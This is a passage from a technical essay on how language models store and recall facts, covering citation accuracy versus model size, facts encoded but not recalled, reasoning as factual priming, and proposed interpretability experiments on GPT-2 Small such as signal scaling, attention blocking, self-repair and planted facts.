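The first term is the signal, and the sum is interference from everything else the model has stored. Two random vectors of length 1 in $N$ dimensions typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{N}$, or 0.01 when $N$ is 10,000. Smith and colleagues assume that the signal grows as a power of the concept's frequency and that $N$ grows as a power of the parameter count. The logarithm of the ratio of signal to interference is then a weighted sum of $\log P$ and $\log S$ plus a constant, which is the form of $z$ in their formula.

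They describe this as motivation for the curve, not a derivation, and write that the data fit the formula but don't rule out others. They also can't check each assumed power separately, because the fit gives only combinations of them. Their explanation is closest to the retrieval account, and the interference resembles the leftover terms that limit the Hebbian memories of Garcia and colleagues. But the formula doesn't depend on whether the stored vectors are in MLPs, attention heads or the subjects' vectors, or on which layer reads them.

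### Floor, ramp and ceiling

Near the bottom of the curve, models mostly write text that looks like references. Llama 3.2 1B produced 215 references, and SourceVerify could confirm 22 of them. Eight of its nine political science references were to the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Qwen3 8B used only 62 first-author surnames in 236 references, and "Smith" appeared in all 24 topics.

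Over the range where quality improves, it rises steadily with the logarithms of model size and frequency. The 405-billion-parameter Llama got 72% of its references fully right, and SourceVerify could not confirm 13%. The 70-billion-parameter model got 63% fully right, with 18% unconfirmed, and the 8-billion-parameter model got 30% fully right, with 42% unconfirmed. The remaining references were partly right, often because a model had named a real paper but given the wrong year, journal or co-author.

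The ceiling on success rates is less certain. The strongest closed models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, scored between 0.76 and 0.81, but DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, reached 0.847. It scored 0.90 on climate change but 0.43 on rural dropout prevention. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the rarer topic, although their rounded coefficients give about 33 trillion. Both figures are long extrapolations from a curve fitted to models with at most 405 billion parameters.

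The invented references seem to come from partial cues. The format of a reference calls for an author's name whatever the topic, and "Smith" fits. Similarly, the relation heads and late MLPs in Pythia 2.8B promote many answers of the requested kind. With *Polyarchy*, by contrast, the model seems to have retained the title but not the year.

Larger models also correctly cite less famous papers. Among correct references, the median paper from Llama 3.1 8B had 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter model. We would expect this if frequently mentioned papers rise above the noise first, but it would also happen if frequency gave an answer a larger early lead or more words that point to it.

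Smith and colleagues couldn't vary how often a topic appeared in training, and two models of the same size can differ in quality by up to 0.23. The number of works on a topic also reflects how many separate facts there are to learn about it. Each model could name any papers, so the scores probably describe its best-known papers. A reference is dozens of tokens long, so one score combines many next-word predictions, most of them easier than the hardest one. One of the researchers co-founded SourceVerify. The other four tested it against human raters on 288 references and found 94.4% agreement. In every disagreement, the service had missed a real paper.

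### Facts that models store but do not recall

When a model gives a wrong reference, it may never have learned the paper, or it may have learned the paper but failed to produce it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, designed a test to tell these cases apart. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, wrote ten questions about each with the help of a language model, and gave the questions to 13 models. Each model answered every question eight times with reasoning on and eight times with it off, about 4.5 million answers in total. A model passes a question if more than half of its gradable answers are right.

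One of the facts is that Bobby Paterson was the bassist who helped form the Scottish band Love and Money. To test whether a model has encoded it, Calderon and colleagues supply the Wikipedia text up to the point where his name appears. These extracts have a median length of 100 words. The model passes if, without reasoning, it correctly continues the text or correctly answers a question placed after it. To count as knowing the fact, the model must correctly answer four questions without the text, two asking for the bassist and two for the band.

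| Share of all facts | Encoded | Recalled directly | Recalled only with reasoning | Encoded but not recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.2% | 14.9% | 10.9% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.6% | 21.5% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1% | 56.6% | 17.9% | 17.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 36.2% | 8.6% | 31.6% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 13.0% |

Without reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro fails to recall 26% of the facts even though it has encoded them, and GPT-5 fails on 34%. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle for the strongest models is recall rather than storage.

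Some of this gap comes from the definitions. If a model had a 90% chance of passing each question, independently of the others, it would pass at least one of two questions 99% of the time and all of four questions 66% of the time. That is a gap of 33 points, even though no question is harder than another. Real results on questions about the same fact aren't independent, so the definitions contribute less than this. Among the facts GPT-5 encodes, it passes both direct questions for 82.9% and all four questions for about 65%, so roughly half of its shortfall appears only when the reverse questions also count.

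The hundred words of context also supply cues, so they may do more than reveal what a model has stored. If the model answers by summing cues, "Bobby Paterson" may be its top answer after a paragraph about the band but not after a short question. In the retrieval account, the paragraph may instead help the model form the pattern that its stored association matches. Both explanations are consistent with a model holding a fact that it can't produce on demand.

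Calderon and colleagues also argue that scaling mainly improves storage, but in the Gemma 3 family both storage and recall improve with size. The share of facts that the model neither encodes nor works out by reasoning falls from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. The share it encodes but can't recall rises from 13% to 32%, though the larger model encodes more than five times as many facts. Among the facts each model encodes, the share it recalls directly grows from 6% at 1 billion to 24% at 4 billion, 37% at 12 billion and 47% at 27 billion.

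### Rare facts and reversed questions

To measure the effect of rarity, Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the least visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encodes 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. Of the facts it encodes, it directly recalls 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones. They conclude that rare facts are mostly encoded but hard to recall.

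Counting failures instead of successes changes the comparison. Rare facts are 11 times as likely as popular ones to be missing from storage (5.5% against 0.5%), but only 2.4 times as likely to fail at recall (36.7% against 15.4%). The factor of 11 is unreliable because 0.5% of the roughly 430 popular facts is about two facts. Still, the small gap between storage success rates near 100% doesn't show that rarity matters less for storage than for recall. The claim that most of this model's errors are recall errors doesn't depend on the choice of scale.

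Reversed questions are harder for nearly all the models. GPT-5 passes the direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it encodes and the reversed ones for 74%. When the models choose from four options, the difference disappears, and nine of the 13 do better on the reversed questions. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models have learned the link in both directions and only have trouble producing the answer in the reversed one.

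A link in one direction would be enough, though. Given four bands, a model could recall each band's bassist and choose the band whose bassist is Bobby Paterson. The options also put the right answer in the prompt, so the model chooses among four candidates instead of the whole vocabulary. A weak cue may be enough for that, and a later layer could amplify a word already in the prompt.

Experiments on training also find that models recognise a fact more easily than they produce it. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught eight open models 150 invented facts, for example that "Hoibalbali" cures a made-up disease. The models learned to judge whether Hoibalbali was the cure before they could name it. After further training on unrelated facts, their ability to name answers collapsed, while their ability to judge them declined more slowly. When retrained with new answers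 to the same questions, the models gave the new answers but accepted both the old and new answers as correct.

These results suggest that a learned association can be strong enough for a yes-or-no judgement but too weak to produce the answer to an open question. They also support the suspicion that editing a fact may leave the old association in place. Davidson and colleagues found that the two abilities appear in the same order on real data in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models could do neither task for facts with little coverage, such as old lottery results, could only judge the answer for facts with somewhat more coverage, and could do both for well-covered facts. A success rate that rises smoothly with coverage may therefore combine two abilities that appear at different levels of coverage.

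### Why reasoning helps with a single fact

Answering a question such as "What year did this inventor enter the hall of fame?" takes no intermediate steps, yet models answer such questions better when they reason first. In the test by Calderon and colleagues, models trained to reason recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that they had encoded but couldn't recall directly, and less than 20% of the facts they hadn't encoded. Reasoning helped Gemini 3 Pro more with rare facts (20.1 points) than with popular ones (11.3), and GPT-5 more with reversed questions (19 points) than with direct ones (12). It also made the models more consistent, so the gain doesn't come only from more varied guesses. The Gemma 3 models weren't specially trained to reason, and step-by-step prompting made them more likely to give at least one right answer but less consistent.

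Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, investigated the cause using models whose reasoning can be switched on and off. They sampled up to 100 answers to each question in two sets of 1,000, to see whether the right answer appeared at all. With reasoning on, the models produced right answers that almost never appeared with it off. They found no evidence that reasoning helped more with complex questions than with simple ones.

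One experiment replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% with reasoning off to 26.2% on one set of questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. A single copy of the sentence helped less than repeating it. On the first set, accuracy rose with filler length up to about 2,048 tokens and then fell. The filler contains no information about the question, so the model must benefit from the additional computation at those positions. But it never did as well with filler as with its own reasoning.

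In another experiment in *Thinking to recall*, Gekhman and Herzig (2026) extracted the facts from the model's reasoning, deleted any statement that gave away the answer, and put the remaining list in the prompt with reasoning off. The list alone recovered most of the benefit of reasoning. They give the example of a model that can't name the tenth king of Nepal directly but can after listing the first nine. They call this factual priming. But a model is significantly less likely to answer correctly if its reasoning contains even one false fact.

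Priming fits summed cues well, since each fact the model writes gives its attention heads another source of support for the answer. It also fits retrieval, because each king's name is a new subject whose associations the early layers can look up. Amplification alone can't explain priming, because it can't put a trailing answer ahead. Balogh's claim about the last MLP could still hold, since that MLP could amplify the answer once the written facts had given it the lead.

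### Prompts that set several conditions

The study of Llama 2 models by Yuksekgonul and colleagues is now mainly of historical interest, but it examined the models' internals as well as their success rates. It covered more than 40,000 prompts in ten datasets. Seven datasets set one condition, such as the director of a film, and three set two, such as a book's author and year of publication, or a word's first and last letters.

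Accuracy rose with attention to the words that stated the conditions, so a linear classifier given only the attention weights on those words could predict errors. It predicted them about as well as the model's own confidence did, though often slightly worse. Combining attention and confidence usually worked best.

This suggests that a fact reaches the answer through attention to the right words, which is consistent with both the retrieval and summed-cue accounts. But the attention weights were also correlated with how famous a basketball player was (rank correlation of at least 0.65). Strong attention may be a sign that the model has learned the name well. When attention is weak and the model answers wrongly, the problem may have begun in the layers that should have added information about the name.

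Yuksekgonul and colleagues also found that models did worse when fewer answers satisfied the conditions. This doesn't contradict Balogh's claim about tightly worded prompts, because a prompt can have few correct answers without its wording making any of them likely to come next. One example is a prompt asking for a word that starts with "e" and ends with "t".

For two conditions, the classifier estimated the probability that the answer would satisfy each one and multiplied the results. The same multiplication gives a baseline for how success should fall as a prompt adds conditions. If a model satisfies each condition 80% of the time, and its successes are independent, it will satisfy two conditions $0.8 \times 0.8 = 64\%$ of the time and three conditions 51% of the time. Other patterns can have the same 80% success on each condition:

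| How the failures fall | Two conditions | Three conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 64% | 51% |
| Half the prompts are easy (100% on each condition), half hard (60%) | 68% | 61% |
| Always on the same prompts | 80% | 80% |
| Never on the same prompt | 60% | 40% |

In the second row, the model treats the conditions independently within each group of prompts. It still scores above the baseline overall because famous subjects are easy on every condition. A researcher who saw 68% and 61% might wrongly conclude that the model looks up the conditions together or that each condition strengthens the others.

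A result below the 64% baseline is just as ambiguous. One condition may overshadow another, or the combined prompt may have fewer correct answers, which makes it harder than the separate prompts that gave the 80% rates. A model asked for any film by a director can choose from dozens, while a model asked for one that also won a particular award may have only one or two options. Even a result of exactly 64% would be ambiguous, because variation in difficulty could raise the rate by as much as competition between cues lowers it.

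None of the three accounts predicts whether adding a second condition will raise or lower the success rate. Under retrieval, a model may have a strong association for each condition but none for the pair. With summed cues, the second condition can add support for the right answer or for a wrong one. An amplifying layer would enlarge the lead of whichever answer is ahead.

### Why a smooth curve fits all three accounts

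Suppose that the support for a fact, wherever in the model it comes from, grows in proportion to the logarithms of model size and topic frequency:

$$m = a\log_{10}P + b\log_{10}S + c$$

If one layer retrieves the answer from its weights, $m$ is what that layer adds. If the answer is a sum of cues that each grow in this way, the total has the same form with larger coefficients. If a late layer enlarges an earlier lead by a gain $g$, the result is

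$$(1+g)\,m = (1+g)a\,\log_{10}P + (1+g)b\,\log_{10}S + (1+g)c$$

which again has the same form. The coefficient of 1.48 that Smith and colleagues found for model size could come from a slope of 1.48 and no amplification, or from a slope of 0.99 and a gain of 0.5. The curve depends only on the product, so even a perfect fit would leave $g$ unknown.

Average recall can rise smoothly with model size even if models learn each fact abruptly. Suppose a model either knows each of 100 facts completely or doesn't know it at all, and the minimum model sizes for these facts are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 1 billion and 100 billion parameters. A model with 10 billion parameters would recall 50 of them, and the average would rise smoothly with size although each fact had a sharp threshold. Smith and colleagues begin their own reasoning with a threshold of this kind. But an average of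 50% could also come from 100 facts that each have a 50% chance of being recalled because the cues for the correct answer and a rival answer are nearly balanced.

A fact that appears often in the training text probably has a stronger stored association, a larger lead before the last layer and more words that point toward it. All three accounts therefore predict that smaller models will complete common facts and larger models will also complete rarer ones, so the effect of frequency can't distinguish between the accounts.

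## Experiments that would tell the accounts apart

Success rates on whole prompts fit all three accounts, so telling them apart requires prompts for which their predictions differ, or changes inside the model. Five experiments would do this. The last MLP of GPT-2 Small is the natural place to start because Balogh claims to find amplification there, but the designs also work on other layers and models. The main measurement is how much the layer adds to the answer's margin. As before, $s$ is the margin when the residual stream enters the layer, $g$ is the gain by which the layer enlarges that margin, and $r$ is the support the layer adds regardless of $s$.

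### Crossing the wording with what the model has learned

The 15 categories in Balogh's test differ in how tightly the prompts are worded, how well GPT-2 Small has learned the facts, and what kind of word completes the prompt. Any of these differences could explain why prompts about historical events did better than prompts about capitals. A cleaner test would vary wording and knowledge separately, which gives four cells.

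| | The model has learned the fact | No stored fact helps |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight wording** | "light travels 300,000 km per" (second) | "The lamp is either red or green. It is not red, so it is" (green) |
| **Loose wording** | "the capital of France is" (Paris) | the birthplace of someone too obscure for the model to have learned about |

Researchers should sort the prompts before they examine the MLP, so that they don't call a prompt tight just because the layer did well on it. They could measure how tightly the wording constrains the answer from readers' completions of versions with invented names, or from the entropy of a different language model's predictions. To find out whether GPT-2 Small has learned a fact, they could test it on several paraphrases other than the prompt used in the experiment.

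The lamp prompt is the most useful for telling the accounts apart. An amplifying layer should increase the lead that the wording alone gives "green". A retrieving layer should not, because no stored association links this lamp to green. If "Paris" enters the layer without a lead, a retrieving layer should raise it but an amplifying layer should not. A layer that supplies only a partial cue should raise colours after the lamp prompt and capitals after the Paris prompt. "Green" would then gain on unrelated words such as "the" but hardly at all on "red". Researchers should therefore measure the answer's margin over two rivals, one of the same kind and one unrelated.

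The number of prompts depends on the size of the difference. Suppose the true success rates in two cells are $p_1$ and $p_2$, and $\bar p$ is their average. To detect the difference 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, each cell needs about

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

To distinguish 40% from 10%, this formula gives 31.5, or 32 prompts per cell. It also implies that a test with Balogh's 10 prompts per category would detect such a difference about a third of the time, and one with 15 a little under half the time. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples better, would detect it only about 15% of the time with 10 prompts, and would need about 38 per cell to detect it 80% of the time. Balogh's 160 prompts would have been enough for four cells of 40.

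Showing that wording and knowledge interact takes more prompts, about 45 per cell if the layer succeeds on 40% of the tight prompts about known facts and 10% of the prompts in each of the other cells. Each prompt also provides less information when it shares wording with others. If prompts come in groups of four that share a sentence frame, and results within a frame correlate at 0.3, then 32 prompts carry about as much information as 17 independent ones, and a cell needs about 61 prompts to match 32 independent ones.

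GPT-2 Small may predict "green" regardless of the word "not", so each lamp prompt needs a reversed twin whose answer is "red", and only pairs that the model gets right should count. The cells should also match in the last word of the prompt and in how common the answers are, because Balogh's failures may have been due more to "is" and to place names than to constraint. Better still, researchers could select prompts with similar values of $s$ in every cell where the model gets the answer right. Amplification with a constant gain then predicts about the same addition in all of these cells.

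### Scaling the answer's signal

A single prompt can't separate amplification from retrieval when both would add the same amount to the margin. Changing the lead while keeping the prompt the same would. Let $t_a$ and $t_b$ be the vocabulary vectors of the answer and its rival, and let $u$ be the vector of length 1 that points from $t_b$ to $t_a$. The part of the stream $x$ that lies along $u$ determines the answer's lead. The experimenter multiplies that part by $\lambda$ and leaves everything else alone:

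$$x_\lambda = x + (\lambda - 1)(x\cdot u)\,u$$

At $\lambda = 1$ nothing changes, at 0 the two words are tied, and at −1 the rival leads by as much as the answer did. The experimenter gives $x_\lambda$ to the MLP, holds the normalisation fixed, and records only what the MLP adds to the margin. The table uses the invented settings from the earlier comparison, for an answer that leads by 2 logits in the unaltered model.

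| Strength of the signal ($\lambda$) | Margin on entry | Retrieval ($r=1$) adds | Amplification ($g=0.5$) adds | Mixture ($g=0.25$, $r=0.5$) adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −2 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |

The three accounts make the same predictions only for the unaltered model. If a layer's exit margin is plotted against its entry margin, the slope of the line is $g$ and the intercept is $r$. A layer that supplies a partial cue would also give a positive intercept, but it would do so for other words of the same kind too. After "the capital of France is", it would support "Rome" about as much as "Paris".

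It is even possible to estimate the slope from the weights before running the experiment. Differentiating the formula for an MLP layer gives, apart from the rescaling by layer normalisation,

$$g \approx \sum_j \text{GELU}'(k_j\cdot x + c_j)\,(k_j\cdot u)\,(v_j\cdot u)$$

A neuron adds to the gain if it responds to the answer's direction and writes in that same direction, like the neuron in the toy example that read and wrote "Paris". If its response and its output have opposite signs, it damps the lead. Measuring the gain from the neurons in this way would remove a weakness of the amplification account, which can otherwise be made to fit any result with a new gain for each prompt.

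*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) is the closest precedent. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, and paired each statement with one that differed only in the asserted fact. In each model, one or two neurons carried 53% to 57% of the effect on the verdict. They moved the activity of those neurons in steps from its value on a statement (+1) to its value on the partner statement (−1), and at each step measured how much each later component contributed to the verdict.

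For 68 of 81 later components, the contribution changed along a line with a slope reliably different from zero. Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at three strengths and tested them at two strengths in between, where the predictions missed by a median of 9% of each component's range of response. Of the 68 components, 52 had negative slopes and opposed the signal, while 16 reinforced it. That ratio can't be generalized to language models as a whole, because the researchers had selected components whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity. The size of the slope correlated with how well the weights of the two components lined up (rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82), which suggests that predicting $g$ in advance is realistic.

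This experiment concerns verdicts on complete statements and follows single components rather than a layer's total output, so researchers would have to adapt it to settle the question about GPT-2 Small. They would also need to be careful in interpreting the height of the line, which Ahmad and colleagues interpret as information that reaches the component by routes other than the neurons they scaled. Similarly, an MLP that still supports "Paris" at zero signal may be retrieving it, or it may be responding to a trace of "Paris" that the vocabulary table doesn't decode.

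A further check is to scale the subject as well. Subtracting the average stream on prompts about other countries from the average on prompts about France gives a rough direction for "France". As that direction shrinks and the visible lead of "Paris" is held fixed, a retrieving layer should add less support for "Paris", whereas an amplifying layer should add the same amount. This test still wouldn't rule out that the vector for "France" carries its capital in coded form.

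The result also depends on the rival chosen. Making "Paris" and "Lyon" equally likely may still leave "Paris" far ahead of "the", so the experimenter should repeat the test with several rivals.

Another danger is scaling too far. Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026) show in *To Copy or Not to Copy* that the useful range can be narrow. They studied prompts that state a false fact and computed the average difference between a model's internal states when the false statement bears on the question and when it doesn't. Adding a multiple of this difference at chosen layers and words switched the model between copying the false answer and recalling the true one.

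With a multiple of 30 at the false answer's position, Gemma2-2B recovered the true answer on up to 66% of one set of questions, compared with almost none before. A smaller, 1-billion-parameter model reached only 25%. A multiple of −3 was enough to push models toward copying. Multiples of 1 and −1 did little. At 100 the output became incoherent, although the score for matching the expected answer often stayed high, so researchers should measure fluency as well as success rate.

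Farahani and colleagues show that scaling can control where an answer comes from, but their experiment doesn't test the three accounts. They scaled a general preference for copying over recall, and the effects on the MLPs were slight. Their scaling factors of 30 and −3 are also hard to interpret, because neither shows how large the change is relative to what the model normally does. It seems better to express each strength as a fraction of a natural difference between two prompts, as Ahmad and colleagues do. Their lines flattened outside the range of that difference, so a slope fitted to extreme values would be wrong.

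### Blocking the attention that carries the answer

One experiment would block the attention heads that supply the answer and measure how the last MLP responds. For capitals in GPT-2 Small, the obvious heads to block are head 8 in layer 9, which retrieves some capitals, and head 0 in layer 10, which strengthens them. The experimenter replaces each head's output on the France prompt with its average output on prompts about other countries, then measures what the last MLP adds to the margin of "Paris". If the MLP only amplifies what attention supplies, it should add nothing or support whichever word now leads. If it retrieves the answer, it should still support "Paris". If the additive account is right, it should keep promoting capitals in general, and "Paris" should lose only the support that came through the blocked heads.

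Head 8 carries both the country's name and its capital, so blocking it may also remove "France" from the last MLP's input. The MLP then could not retrieve the capital even if it had stored the fact. The experiment has to remove "Paris" from the residual stream and leave "France" in.

This may be possible, because attention depends on only part of a head's output. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces which parts of earlier outputs make a head attend to a particular word. Most of these signals are one-dimensional. Removing some of them often changed the model's performance on one task but left the residual stream nearly identical (cosine similarity of about 0.99), so this is a much gentler intervention than deleting a head. The method works on one prompt at a time, and in GPT-2 Small the signals changed with the order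 of the names in the sentence, so the right heads to block may differ between wordings.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, did part of this experiment on a 7-billion-parameter model with 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced the output of one attention layer at the last word with its output on other prompts, and measured how each later layer's contribution to the top word's logit changed. Late MLPs normally lowered that logit, but they lowered it less when the replaced attention layer was one that had promoted the word.

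So those MLPs had a negative slope. They depended on the signal from attention, as Balogh's account requires, but they damped it. This agrees with the studies of GPT-2 Small in which the last layer pulled predictions away from the fact. The experiment removed only one attention layer at a time, and the others still contributed, so it doesn't show what the MLPs would do if an answer's signal disappeared completely. Yan and Jia's blocking of earlier answers in a list is another partial version of the test, but it concerns how models suppress repeated answers.

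### Self-repair

McGrath and colleagues also found a reason to distrust such experiments. After they removed an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more than in the intact model. They called this the Hydra effect. When they ablated middle layers, this effect and the weaker damping by late MLPs together restored about 70% of the lost logit. A researcher who judged the removed layer by the final prediction would therefore have greatly underestimated its importance.

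Researchers now call this self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure it by comparing a head's direct contribution to the answer's logit with how far the logit falls when the head is removed. If a head adds 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, other components have made up 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in many later layers of several model families on ordinary text, whereas McGrath and colleagues had used only factual prompts. The repair was incomplete on average and varied a lot from one word to the next. Removing a head that contributed positively sometimes raised the answer's logit.

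Part of the repair comes from the final normalisation. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream shorter, so the normalisation divides by a smaller number and enlarges the remaining logits. By a rough measure, this made up for around 30% of a head's direct contribution. The effect matters less for the margin between two logits than for a single logit. If all logits grow by 2%, a logit of 15 gains 0.3, but a margin of 2 gains only 0.04. Setting a head's output to zero distorts the normalisation most, so Rushing and Nanda suggest either avoiding that method or holding the normalisation fixed.

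Another part of the repair comes from neurons in the last MLP. Some of them counteract an earlier head's output, and do so less when that head is removed. These neurons differ from prompt to prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that contributed most to the repair on more than 16% of the words examined.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair has a single explanation, which Rushing and Nanda doubted. In their view, later components always oppose an earlier component in proportion to its strength. Ablating that component removes the opposition, and nothing new switches on. They attribute at most 4.5% of the repair they examined to normalisation. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier 30%, because they studied verdicts and a different set of components. If they're right, an ablation is one more point on the line in the scaling experiment, and measuring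 several strengths is more informative than deleting a component.

But some components look like reserves. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 Small completes with "Mary". The model favors "Mary" over "John" by a margin of 2.57. Removing the three heads that mainly copy the name to the end changes this margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects. Ahmad and colleagues tested ten heads in the same circuit and found that seven followed their straight-line rule, all with negative slopes, so the two descriptions may overlap.

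*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) separately measures how backup heads and suppressing heads respond as Pythia-410M loses ten heads one after another. The backup heads contributed more, and the heads that had suppressed the copied word gradually stopped suppressing it. Cutting only the removed heads' direct input to the backup heads produced hardly any response in the backups. Results from cutting this direct input therefore need not hold when the heads are removed entirely, or vice versa.

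No later layer can compensate for removing the last MLP, but compensation can confound an experiment that blocks the attention before it. Backup components in layers 10 and 11 may still supply "Paris". The MLP's continued support for that answer would then look like retrieval, even though the MLP was amplifying a signal that the block had failed to stop.

After the block, researchers can check whether it worked by measuring the margin on entry to the last MLP. If "Paris" still leads there, the block failed. Researchers can then remove the backups too, or hold them at the outputs they had in the intact model, as Gong and colleagues did. To find the backups, that team ranked heads by how much more their removal mattered once the main heads were gone. This ranking picked out the eight known backups with a score of 0.941, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best method that examined only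 the intact model scored 0.665.

Removing the connections that a search finds, then repeating the search, is a simple way to find out whether self-repair is a serious problem for a given set of facts. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) did this for the connections that four models used to represent whether something is alive, and found almost nothing to replace them. The search could still have missed a larger or more spread-out backup.

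### Planting facts in a known place

Nobody knows where GPT-2 Small keeps the capital of France, so nobody can tell whether a test that reports retrieval is right. Facts that the researchers plant themselves would provide an answer key. They could make three copies of the model and teach each the same 150 invented facts in a different way:

- They train only the last MLP and freeze all other weights.
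- They train only earlier layers, so that the answer reaches the last MLP from outside.
- They write partial cues by hand, so that one component promotes everything associated with the subject, another promotes all answers of the requested kind, and only the sum favours the right one.

They would then run the scaling and blocking experiments on each copy. A good test should find support at zero signal in the copy that stores the facts in its last MLP, and none in the copy that stores them in earlier layers. With 150 facts in each copy, the researchers can count how often the test is wrong. They can also compare the model's natural facts with the planted ones. If "Paris" behaves like the facts in the last MLP, that supports retrieval there, and if it behaves like the facts in earlier layers, that supports amplification. This evidence rests on resemblance, but it is stronger than a single ablation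 can provide.

An experimenter could also set a model's weights directly instead of training them. The Hebbian formula of Garcia and colleagues writes a list of facts into an MLP's weights. To build an amplifying layer, the experimenter could give the last MLP a few extra neurons that read an answer's direction and write it back with a gain chosen in advance. The scaling test should recover that gain. If it doesn't, there is little reason to trust its estimates for natural facts.

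Much of what these experiments need already exists. Ravfogel and colleagues trained models that keep facts in the subjects' own vectors, and Davidson and colleagues taught eight open models 150 invented facts. Ravfogel's models would be a particularly hard test, because their MLPs only select an answer that the stream already contains. If the scaling experiment indicates retrieval in such a model, it can't distinguish retrieval from selection.

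An invented name in a planted fact may hint at its answer, as "Schopenhauer" hints at philosophy, so a second set of model copies should learn the same names with shuffled answers. Training only the last MLP may also fail, because that layer can use the name only if attention brings it to the final word, and the frozen heads may not do this for unfamiliar names. Using real countries with false capitals would avoid this problem, but the true capital would then compete with the planted one.

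The most serious worry about planted facts is that a test that works on them may not work on facts the model learned naturally. Training on a thousand repetitions of "the capital of X is Y" probably changes the weights differently than training on mentions scattered across a huge body of text. Varying the amount of training and the number of paraphrases would show how much this matters.

### Repeating the transplant with more pairs

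Balogh copied neuron activity between five pairs of country prompts, and this never transferred the first country's capital. After $n$ failures and no successes, the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate is $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, which is 45% for five pairs and 5% for 59. Testing 12 layers at two word positions means 24 tests, so reaching the same 5% limit while keeping the overall risk of a false conclusion at 5% takes 121 pairs. Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, would take 140.

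The 15 countries in Lv and colleagues' study give 210 ordered pairs, but each country appears in 28 of them, so one unusual country could distort the result. Using more countries and several relations would be safer. The names in the two prompts of a pair should also have the same number of tokens, so that each position in one prompt has a counterpart in the other.

For each pair, the experimenter copies the full output of one MLP or attention layer from one prompt into the other, at either the last token of the name or the last word of the prompt, and measures how much the margin between the two capitals changes. If the retrieval account is right, copying a few early or middle MLP layers at the name should make the model answer the France prompt with Italy's capital. Under the additive account, every layer should move the margin a little, and none should be enough to change the answer alone.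 Swapping France for Italy hides any support for capitals in general, so some pairs should keep the country and change the relation, for example from capital to currency.

A successful transplant from the last MLP would not refute amplification. On the Italy prompt, the layer may already have enlarged the lead of "Rome", so its output would support "Rome" whichever account is right. To avoid this problem, the experimenter can first scale the lead of "Rome" to zero on the Italy prompt, then copy the MLP's new output. If the layer only amplifies an existing lead, that output would not support "Rome".

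The direction of the transplant also matters when a model has redundant paths. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) explains that disrupting components one at a time finds all the parts of a chain in which every step is necessary, but misses paths that can replace each other, because the answer survives the loss of any one of them. Restoring components one at a time in a disrupted model finds the replaceable paths but misses most of the chain. For example, if two heads can each deliver "Paris" alone, disrupting only one has no effect, but restoring either brings "Paris" back. Researchers should therefore run both versions, especially since Hochman and colleagues found second paths for about four in five facts.

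Hochman and colleagues have done part of this experiment, though only with whole layers. Another of their tests shows how unnatural activity can mislead. They copied the name's vector from the layer at which it needed no more processing into every layer, including the earliest. The model should have had everything it needed, yet Llama failed on 37% of the prompts and Qwen on 63%. The early layers had probably never received such a vector in training. Someone who saw only the failures might wrongly conclude that the vector lacked the answer.

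The table summarises the predictions. They concern the last MLP at the final word, except for the transplant, which covers every layer.

| Experiment | Amplification | Independent retrieval | Summed partial cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing wording with knowledge | Helps any answer that leads on entry, including "green" | Helps known facts in tight or loose wording, but not "green" | Helps all answers of the right kind, so "green" gains on "the" but not on "red" |
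| Scaling the signal | A sloping line through zero | A flat line above zero | A flat line above zero, for the answer and others of its kind |
| Blocking attention | Support for the answer disappears or moves to the new leader | Support remains if the subject's name still arrives | Support for the whole kind remains, and the answer loses the blocked heads' share |
| Planting facts | Natural facts behave like those planted in earlier layers | Natural facts behave like those planted in the last MLP | Natural facts behave like those built from separate cues |
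| Transplanting activity | The last MLP passes on nothing once the answer's lead is zero | A few MLP layers at the subject's name bring the answer with them | Many layers move the margin, and none is enough alone |
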